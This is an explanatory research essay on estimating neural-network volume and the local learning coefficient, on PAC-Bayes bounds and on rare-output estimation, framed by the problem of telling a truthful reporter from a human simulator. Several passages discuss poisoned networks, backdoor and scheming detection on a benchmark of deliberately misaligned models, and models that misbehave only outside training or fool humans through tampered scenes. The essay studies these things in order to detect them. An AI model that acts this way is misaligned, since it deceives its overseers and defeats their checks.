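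Suppose a model has 3.4 million parameters, and the neighbourhood extends 1 unit along half of the axes and 100 units along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. Nearly every random direction mixes short and long axes almost evenly, and the short ones limit r, the distance to the neighbourhood's edge, to about 1.4. The estimate from sampled directions is therefore too small by a factor of (10/1.4)^3,400,000, or about 2.9 million orders of magnitude. The average over all possible directions is correct, but it depends on directions so rare that no practical sample contains one.

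Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often from flat directions, where the outputs change slowly. They stretch each random direction along the flat axes, shrink it along the steep ones, and correct the result for the uneven sampling. In the example, stretching the directions by 10 along the long axes and shrinking them by 10 along the short ones has the same effect as reshaping the neighbourhood into a ball of radius 10, so every direction gives the right volume.

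To measure the volume of a real network, Scherlis and Belrose have to find out which directions are flat. A full table of curvatures for 31 million parameters would have nearly 10^15 entries, so they use the running average of the squared slope for each parameter, which the optimizer Adam already stores. On a network small enough to compute the full table, these averages worked much better than the table, which barely improved on the plain version of the method. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and have no firm explanation.

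Scherlis and Belrose can rank such variants without knowing the true volume, because the estimator very rarely overestimates. The chance that it is too high by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m, so a much larger estimate is almost certainly a better one. But the estimator can underestimate by any amount, and they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. They suggest checking the estimates with a slower method that combines noisy gradient steps at a series of temperatures.

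### A language model and a poisoned image network

For a trained copy of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance of drawing a network within 0.01 nats is 1 in 10^(360 million). Training may still have been likely to produce such a model, because every model that predicts text well may have a tiny volume, and the posterior depends only on how these volumes compare.

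The exponent corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number takes only about 1 billion bits and reproduces the model almost exactly. The estimated volume is therefore probably far too low, unless many of the trained weights are very unlikely under the initialization distribution.

The result also depends on the tolerance. Between most of the tolerances Scherlis and Belrose tried, Pythia's volume changed roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to the power d/2. At that rate, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats would shrink the volume by another 31 million orders of magnitude.

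Pythia's local volume fell throughout training, quickly at first and then more smoothly. This fits the idea that a network needs a longer description as it learns more.

Scherlis and Belrose tested whether bad models have less volume by training two copies of a 3.4-million-parameter image network on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, and the other was "poisoned" by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around step 30,000, around when its results on the validation images and the poison images diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think the extra objective first slowed learning and later led the network to overfit, which takes more information.

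The difference also appeared in volumes measured only on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. This is the most promising result for safety, because a tester would not need to know which inputs trigger the bad behaviour. But a poisoned network has to learn wrong answers as well as right ones, whereas a human simulator could fit the training data with a single rule, which might need fewer bits than truthful translation.

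### Small volumes in good models

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also found that poisoning reduced volume. It applied Huang's method to networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but defined the neighbourhood by low training loss instead of similar outputs. Adding wrongly labelled images equal to about 3% of the training set was usually enough to reduce the volume noticeably.

But correctly labelled images also reduced the volume. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images scored 97.7% on test images, against 67.5% for one trained on only 60. When the study measured volume by the loss on those 60 images alone, the better network had the smaller volume. A small volume can therefore mean that a model has learned a lot, harmful or not. Poisoned data reduced volume more than the same amount of correct data did, but a tester given only the finished model doesn't know how much of either went into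 it.

In modular arithmetic, where the networks had to calculate remainders, longer training barely changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose sharply and volume fell. The better solution is probably simple as an algorithm but sensitive to small changes in the weights. Local volume and description length can therefore give different answers about which of two networks is simpler.

### What the precision allows

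A 1% error in Pythia's exponent changes the estimated volume by 3.6 million orders of magnitude. To estimate the volume to within a factor of ten, we would need to know the exponent to one part in 360 million. At Pythia's rate of about 12 orders of magnitude per parameter, a method with a 1% error in the exponent could estimate the volume to within a factor of ten only for networks with up to about eight parameters.

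The odds of training finding one reporter rather than another depend on the difference between the exponents of their volumes. If one reporter is 20 bits simpler and each extra bit of complexity halves the volume, the volumes differ by only about six orders of magnitude. Measuring that difference would require the errors in the two volume estimates to be almost equal, so that they cancel.

The example with 3.4 million parameters shows how this can fail. If a second network's neighbourhood reaches 101 units along the long axes instead of 100, its volume is about 7,300 orders of magnitude larger. But the short axes still limit the typical distance in a random direction, so that distance hardly changes and the plain estimate grows by a factor of only about 28. Using the same random directions for both networks would remove most of the sampling noise but not recover the missing orders of magnitude.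 Adjusting for flat directions helps only if it works equally well for both networks. Scherlis and Belrose recognise that the adjustment might favour one network, so they always report the plain estimate as well.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* argues that these errors don't matter when the volumes differ by more than the errors. Its image networks kept the same ranking when it used 50 directions instead of 500. In modular arithmetic and a simple task with points on a spiral, however, volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between networks trained on different amounts of data. The method can therefore show which of two networks has more volume around it when the difference is large, but not how likely training is to find each one.

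Errors in the volume estimates for two reporters are more likely to cancel when both share a predictor with frozen weights, because only the parameters added to the predictor then contribute to the volume. But at Pythia's rate of about 12 per parameter, even 1,000 added parameters would give an exponent of about 12,000, and a 1% error in that exponent would change the volume by 120 orders of magnitude.

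### One neighbourhood among many

Even an exact measurement of local volume would not give a function's total volume, because the same function can occupy many separate neighbourhoods. For example, reordering a network's hidden units produces a vast number of copies. These copies matter little when comparing two networks of the same architecture if both have the same number of them. But a function may also have neighbourhoods that no reordering connects, and nobody knows how many. If a bad model has a local volume a thousand times smaller than a good model's but a million times as many neighbourhoods of that size, its total volume is a thousand times larger than the good model's.

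The straight-line condition also leaves out parts of the anchor's own region. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Weights of 2 and 1/2 give the same output, and a curve of equivalent settings connects the two pairs. But halfway along the straight line between them, the weights are 1.5 and 0.75, which makes the output 12.5% too large. With a tight tolerance, the second pair is therefore outside the neighbourhood, even though it computes the same function.

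The choice of inputs has the opposite effect. Scherlis and Belrose measured Pythia's outputs on only 20 stretches of text, so the neighbourhood may include networks that behave quite differently on other text. To separate a truthful reporter from a human simulator, we would need to include tampered scenes, and both volumes would depend on which scenes we chose.

To turn volume into the probability that SGD produces a given behaviour, we would also need the volume hypothesis or a replacement for it. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of the starting parameters from which training leads to that behaviour. This volume would correspond almost exactly to the probability under SGD, but they have not yet tried to estimate it.

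### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant parameters, provides another measure. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how quickly the volume around a trained model shrinks as we allow less extra loss. If the volume with at most ε of extra loss is roughly c × ε^λ for small ε, the LLC is the exponent λ. With two parameters x and y, for example:

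| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Effect on volume of dividing ε by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 100 times smaller |
| x², with y irrelevant | 1/2 | 10 times smaller |
| x⁴, with y irrelevant | 1/4 | about 3 times smaller |

Each parameter adds 1/2 to the LLC if the loss rises quadratically as the parameter moves from its trained value, and nothing if changing it makes no difference. A network with d parameters therefore has an LLC of at most d/2, and redundancy lowers it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes that smooth changes of coordinates don't affect the LLC. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can therefore change the local volume but not the LLC.

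The LLC is related to the posterior because n training examples can distinguish differences in loss of about 1/n. The relevant volume is then about c × n^(−λ). If regions A and B have the same lowest loss, the odds between them are

P(A) / P(B) ≈ (c_A / c_B) × n^(λ_B − λ_A).

As *Patterning* (2026) explains, the posterior favors the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal. Suppose solution A has an LLC of 100 and solution B has an LLC of 102. With a million examples, the odds are 10^12 to 1 in favor of A if their constant factors are equal. But if B's constant is 10^20 times larger, the odds are 10^8 to 1 in favor of B, and A overtakes it only after 10^10 examples. The LLC leaves out this constant, which is one reason Scherlis and Belrose measured volume itself.

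A low LLC is also a reason to expect a solution from Bayesian inference, but not necessarily from gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether this geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Estimating the coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a practical way to estimate the LLC. Starting from the trained parameters, they take many small steps that combine three things: a move down the slope of the loss, some random noise, and a weak pull back towards the start. The noise pushes the parameters uphill, and the estimate is

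λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where β sets how strongly the loss holds the parameters back against the noise. At equilibrium, a direction with ordinary curvature adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss whether it is steep or gentle, so it adds 1/2 to the estimate. A direction with no effect adds nothing.

The walk needs far more computation than measuring distances in a hundred directions, and its settings affect the result. If the pull is too weak, the parameters can drift into a different region, and if it is too strong, they explore very little. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that without a known true value, it can be hard to tell whether the walk has run long enough. Researchers have exact values for deep linear networks, which have layers but no activation functions, and Lau and colleagues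 applied their estimator to such networks with up to 100 million parameters.

The true LLC of a large transformer is unknown, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues looked for an independent check on LLC estimates (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025). They proved that a model with learning coefficient λ allows a code for n examples that is only about λ log n longer than the best possible code. The proof gives shorter code words to models with larger volumes. The result suggests that a model with a higher LLC is harder to compress.

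They tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at different stages of training. They compressed each model, for example by rounding its weights to fewer possible values, until its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated LLC tended to be less compressible, and for rounding the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates track some real form of complexity in large models, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to calculate odds. With a million examples, an error of 1% in an LLC of 1,000 changes the odds by a factor of 10^60.

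*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists other uses of the LLC, including identifying stages of learning in small transformers and studying a reward model (a model that scores answers) with 9 billion parameters. It also names gaps in the earlier work on models of this size. Researchers had no independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with, and no standard for how far the walk may move the parameters. They also had not shown that the LLC adds anything to the Fisher information, an older measure of how much each parameter matters.

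### Looking for hidden bad behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume could eventually help detect backdoors, scheming and other hidden behaviour. A model that secretly works out whether to behave well might need extra computation, which would leave it with a smaller volume. EleutherAI, the research group where they developed the method, later tested this idea on POSER, a benchmark that includes deliberately misaligned language models.

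In earlier work on POSER, adding strong random noise to the models' internal activations changed the outputs of misaligned models more than those of aligned ones, and EleutherAI reproduced this result. When EleutherAI added noise to the weights instead, as the local-volume method does, the misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less on average than the aligned models' did. The misaligned models therefore had slightly larger estimated volumes, the opposite of what the idea predicts, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. Restricting the noise to the layer used in the earlier work didn't resolve the disagreement.

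EleutherAI also tried to detect inputs on which a model behaves abnormally. It scored each method by the chance that an abnormal input ranks above a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Treating inputs with a small local volume as suspicious scored an average of 0.38 over eight datasets. A refined version, which compared the distances in a fixed set of directions with those for trusted inputs, averaged 0.57 over ten datasets. The best method based on activations averaged 0.76, also over ten.

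In a separate study of random networks, EleutherAI found that larger weights and more layers did not reduce local volume, although earlier work had linked both to more complex functions. Networks with ReLU and GELU units had similar volumes when trained on modular addition, but more of the GELU networks went on to solve new problems. After these results, the group had no plans to continue working on local volume.

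These tests are evidence against using local volume as a general detector of bad models, but they don't show that good and bad models have equal total volumes. Adding noise to one trained network measures how sensitive that network is, and a misaligned model isn't necessarily more sensitive than an aligned one that has learned just as much.

The LLC could have the same problem. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introduction to the LLC, lists anomaly detection as a possible use, but there seems to be no published test on models with hidden bad behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) suggests one way to design such a test. It argues that a trained model's LLC can be estimated in settings it wasn't trained on, if the model is near a local minimum of the loss there. A truthful reporter could be near one on tampered scenes with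 correct labels. A human simulator would get many of those labels wrong, so small changes to its weights might well lower the loss, and its LLC there might have no clear meaning. Using each reporter's own answers as the labels would avoid this problem, but the two estimates would then be for different losses.

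## Whether a probability can replace a guarantee over all consistent models

Even exact volumes would give only a probability that training returns a bad model, and Christiano and colleagues want a training method that never returns one. A probability gives little weight to the functions that training almost never finds, which are most of the functions that fit the data, but it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. A guarantee needs fewer assumptions but may be impossible to obtain.

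### Reasons to demand a guarantee

Christiano and colleagues worry most about methods that stop working suddenly. A method that works only while AI systems can't outsmart people could fail soon after systems surpass people in some important area. Experiments on earlier systems might give no clear warning, and if AI improves quickly, researchers may not have time to develop a replacement. A failure rate measured on today's systems is of little help because the method still works on those systems. A method that is safe regardless of how the predictor works would stay safe as predictors improve.

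Studying the worst case is also practical, because a thought experiment with a simple predictor can refute a proposal in much less time than it takes to train a network, and it can cover problems that current models are too weak to show. Paul Christiano and colleagues think a method for the worst case might even be easier to design than one that works in practice, since they can use greatly simplified examples. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

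Their standard does allow arguments about plausibility. They describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it fails, including the bad reporter that training would find. The builder may reply that the case is implausible, either because its details are inconsistent or because training would find the truthful reporter instead. Estimates of volume could support the second argument. If truthful reporters had a million times the volume of human simulators in the breaker's case, the breaker would have to explain why training would still find a simulator.

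The game also doesn't require the training data to eliminate every bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues consider penalties meant to make training prefer one consistent reporter to another. They suspect that some bad reporter can always pass a set of consistency checks, and that a preference for simple models is therefore extremely important. The worst case they have in mind mainly concerns how the predictor works.

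### Reasons to accept a probability

A literal guarantee over every consistent function is impossible for a flexible network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a large enough network can fit all its training labels and still give any combination of answers on further inputs. So for every tampered scene without a label, some consistent function gives the wrong answer. The same is true of ordinary tasks. Some functions that fit 10,000 handwritten digits misread every new digit, but engineers still use networks to read digits because training practically never returns such a function.

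For guess-and-check, the probability of a bad model is

P(bad | S) = P(bad and consistent) / P(S),

where the numerator is the total volume of the bad functions that fit the training data S, and P(S) is the total volume of all functions that fit. If the numerator is 10^−620 and P(S) is 10^−608, the probability is 10^−12, or one in a trillion. If SGD finds no group of functions more than ten times as often as guess-and-check does, the risk under SGD is at most one in 100 billion.

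Both parts of this calculation are hard to establish. The factor of ten comes from common functions on MNIST, and it may be much larger for rare ones. A safety argument also needs an upper limit on the volume of bad functions, but current estimates of local volume tend to be too low.

### A limit on the average error

If "bad" means inaccurate on ordinary inputs, a theorem gives a limit without any measurement of the bad functions. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the average error of models drawn at random from some distribution. Valle Pérez and colleagues use one that applies to guess-and-check:

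−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Here m is the number of training examples. The error ε is the share of wrong answers on new inputs from the same source as the training inputs, averaged over the consistent functions, weighted by their volume. The probability that an unrepresentative training set makes the bound fail is at most δ.

With 10,000 training examples, a δ of 1%, and a P(S) of e^−1,400 (about 10^−608), the right-hand side is (1,400 + 14.5)/9,999 = 0.1415, so the average error is at most 13.2%. If all 2^10,000 ways of labelling the examples had the same volume, P(S) would be 2^−10,000 and the limit on the average error would be about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The bound is useful only if random networks produce the correct labels far more often than chance.

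Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S) with a Gaussian process for three sets of 10,000 images, each sorted into two groups. For a convolutional network, the results were:

| Data | Actual error | PAC-Bayes limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The limits are too high, but they rank the tasks correctly and rise with the actual error when some labels are wrong. They also depend on the assumed spread of the random weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the spread they had measured in networks trained with SGD, the limits rose above 50%.

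In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) derived a version of the PAC-Bayes bound that holds with high probability instead of only limiting the average error. They tested it on 19 architectures and five image data sets. It predicted the effects of the data and the architecture well, but it can't capture differences between optimizers. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) cautions that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to P(S) or to performance on new data.

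The general theorem also covers SGD. If SGD finds no function more than k times as often as guess-and-check does, we only need to add ln k to the numerator. For k = 10, this adds 2.3 to 1,414.5, so the limit hardly changes, but the probability of a particular bad model could still rise tenfold.

A related calculation limits the probability of returning an inaccurate model. A function with an error of ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, all the consistent functions with at least that error therefore have a total volume of at most (1 − ε)^m. Their volume can exceed 100 times this amount for at most 1% of training sets. Dividing 100 × (1 − ε)^m by P(S) gives the following limits for the same example:

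| A model is bad if its error is at least | Limit on the probability of a bad model |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10^−359 |
| 15% | 10^−96 |
| 14% | 10^−45 |
| 13% | none |

Guess-and-check will therefore almost never return a model that gets a fifth of its ordinary inputs wrong, even though a huge number of such functions fit the data. But this calculation gives no protection against error rates of 13% or less.

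### Rare failures and new conditions

A human simulator can stay within the PAC-Bayes limit on error, as it can with the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues. If one in 10,000 scenes involves tampering that people can't detect, a simulator that gets all of these wrong has an error of only 0.01%. With 10,000 training examples, the PAC-Bayes limit is at least about 0.15%, even if P(S) is 1. Lowering it to 0.01% would take about 14 million examples if P(S) stayed at e^−1,400, and P(S) usually falls as the number of labels grows.

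More data wouldn't solve the problem. If researchers collect the 14 million training scenes from the same source as the later scenes, about 1,400 will involve undetectable tampering, and people will label those wrongly. If researchers leave out the scenes people can't judge, the simulator will satisfy any limit on the average error.

Rare errors are also more dangerous in the SmartVault than their frequency suggests, because the system searches for actions whose results look good. If one action sequence in 10,000 fools the reporter and the search compares a million sequences, about 100 of them will fool it. Those sequences may well look best, since they only have to make the diamond appear safe. The average error over ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to the error on the sequence the system chooses.

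### Bad luck and ignorance

Two situations can have the same probability of failure in a single training run but very different consequences over many runs. In the first, each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a bad model. In the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the human simulator is the simpler reporter, in which case nearly every run returns it. Otherwise, almost none do.

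| | Independent failures | All runs fail or none do |
|---|---|---|
| One run fails | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At least one of 1,000 runs fails | 63% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three runs fail | 0.0003% | 0.1% |

If failures are independent, a company that trains 1,000 models will probably get at least one bad one. But it can protect itself by training three reporters for each vault and taking the majority answer, or by looking more closely at any scene where they disagree. This doesn't help in the second situation, where the simulator is simpler, because all three reporters give the same wrong answer and their agreement is falsely reassuring.

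Uncertainty about which reporter is simpler can also matter more than the odds we calculate from volumes. Suppose we are 90% sure that the truthful reporter is 20 bits simpler than the simulator, and otherwise expect the simulator to be 20 bits simpler. If each bit halves the volume, the risk per run is about one in a million in the first case and almost 100% in the second, so the overall risk is about 10%. It would still be about 10% if the difference were 50 bits. Only evidence about which reporter is simpler can reduce this risk.

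Successful runs provide such evidence about the predictor they used, but less about the next one. Suppose the truthful reporter is 10 bits simpler than the simulator with today's predictor. If a larger predictor makes translation 20 bits longer and the simulator stays the same, the risk rises from 0.1% to 99.9%. So if training follows volume, it can fail as suddenly as Christiano and colleagues fear, even after thousands of successful runs.

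Computer scientists have a standard for randomized algorithms that combines a probability with a guarantee. The Miller-Rabin test for prime numbers, for example, uses random choices and can wrongly report a composite number as prime. For every composite number, the probability of this error is at most 1/4 in each round and less than one in a trillion after 20 independent rounds. The guarantee covers all numbers, and the probability comes only from the algorithm's own random choices.

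For reporters, the same standard would require a low probability of failure for every plausible predictor, where only the random choices in training vary. Nobody would need to estimate how likely each kind of predictor is. A consistent function with negligible volume would no longer count against a method, but a type of predictor for which the simulator is the simpler reporter would still count against it. Repeating the training would help only if the probability of failure for each predictor were well below one half.

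### How often one trained model fails

Researchers can study how often a model fails after training, regardless of how likely training was to produce it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call one version of this problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given property on random inputs from a given source, when the property is too rare to show up in random tests. The model's parameters stay fixed, so this probability does not depend on the model's volume in parameter space.

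Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a transformer with one, two or four layers would give a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its top prediction for random strings, such as mixtures of tokens from Python code. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured those probabilities by running the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 2^16 (65,536) times.

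They compared two types of method for estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 100,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000. The second type, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that produces the rare output. Its best version splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines each first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare output.

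Both types of method did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model computing SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input with a particular output is computationally infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. Similarly, a model might misbehave only when it recognizes that it is no longer in training. To look for such a model, Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give every possible later input at least a tiny probability.

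*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would generally be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into more common stages, much as a one-in-a-million event could consist of six one-in-ten steps. It often did better than combining activations when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, combining activations could do better because it tends to overestimate. That bias might well be preferable in a safety test, but these experiments also used only small transformers.

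Larger models also occasionally give harmful answers by chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times, sampling tokens at random. To estimate such rates from fewer answers, the researchers shift the model's activations so that harmful answers become more common, then correct for the shift. With this method, they can estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But even an innocent rewording of a request can change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

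If people send a model a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million rate of harmful answers means an average of one a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict risks at this scale from small tests. They measure how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest requests to the riskier ones that should turn up in a larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so it would lose its basis if people changed how they use the model.

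All these methods can reveal a bad model after training, even one that training was very unlikely to return, but they need a way to recognize a failure. Angell and colleagues use an automatic judge that can tell from the text whether an answer is harmful. The reporter's "yes" is a failure only if the diamond is gone, and a judge who sees the same convincing video as the human can't tell whether it is. Researchers could measure the failure rate in a simulated vault, where they know the diamond's location, but to measure it in a real vault they would need the truthful reporter that they are trying to build.

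### A guarantee below a complexity limit

A possible compromise is to demand safety only for consistent functions below a certain complexity. This would ignore very long and contrived functions and wouldn't require exact volumes. For functions that make errors on ordinary inputs, training data can provide this guarantee. Fewer than 2^1,001 functions have descriptions of up to 1,000 bits. With 99% probability, about 70,000 random training examples are enough to eliminate all of those with an error rate of at least 1%.

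No amount of such data eliminates the human simulator, since it makes no errors on the easy scenes. The compromise therefore works only if the simulator is longer than the limit and the truthful reporter is shorter. If the truthful reporter were also too long, the guarantee would apply only to functions that nobody wants. On the small grid in the Game of Life example, a limit of 1,000 bits would include the 500-bit dictionary and exclude the 5,000-bit simulator. On the large grid, the dictionary could be longer than the simulator, so any limit that included the truthful reporter would also include the simulator.

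More generally, if translation becomes more complex as predictors grow, the complexity limit might have to rise until it includes the simulator. A simulator that reuses the predictor's own model of people might fall below almost any useful limit. It is also hard to prove that a simulator lies above the limit, because we have to rule out every short description of it, including those that nobody has thought of.

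A limit on description length can also admit small variants of the truthful reporter. Suppose the truthful reporter takes 1,000 bits to describe, and one that lies under a single rare condition takes 12 more. To exclude the second reporter, we would have to set the limit within about 1% of the truthful reporter's length. A weaker guarantee could allow sufficiently rare failures, but we would again need a probability to decide whether they are rare enough.

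We would also need the probability that training returns a function whose description length is above the limit, unless this could never happen. Weight decay and similar penalties discourage complexity but don't set a strict limit on description length. Training data rule out most complex functions that could fit only by luck, but not complex variants of a good reporter that differ from it only on unseen inputs. Together, these variants could have a considerable volume.

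Researchers could lower the limit on the reporter's size until only one kind of reporter still fits the easy scenes, so they would not have to choose a limit in advance. If size is a good measure of complexity, this procedure keeps the simpler of the truthful reporter and the human simulator.
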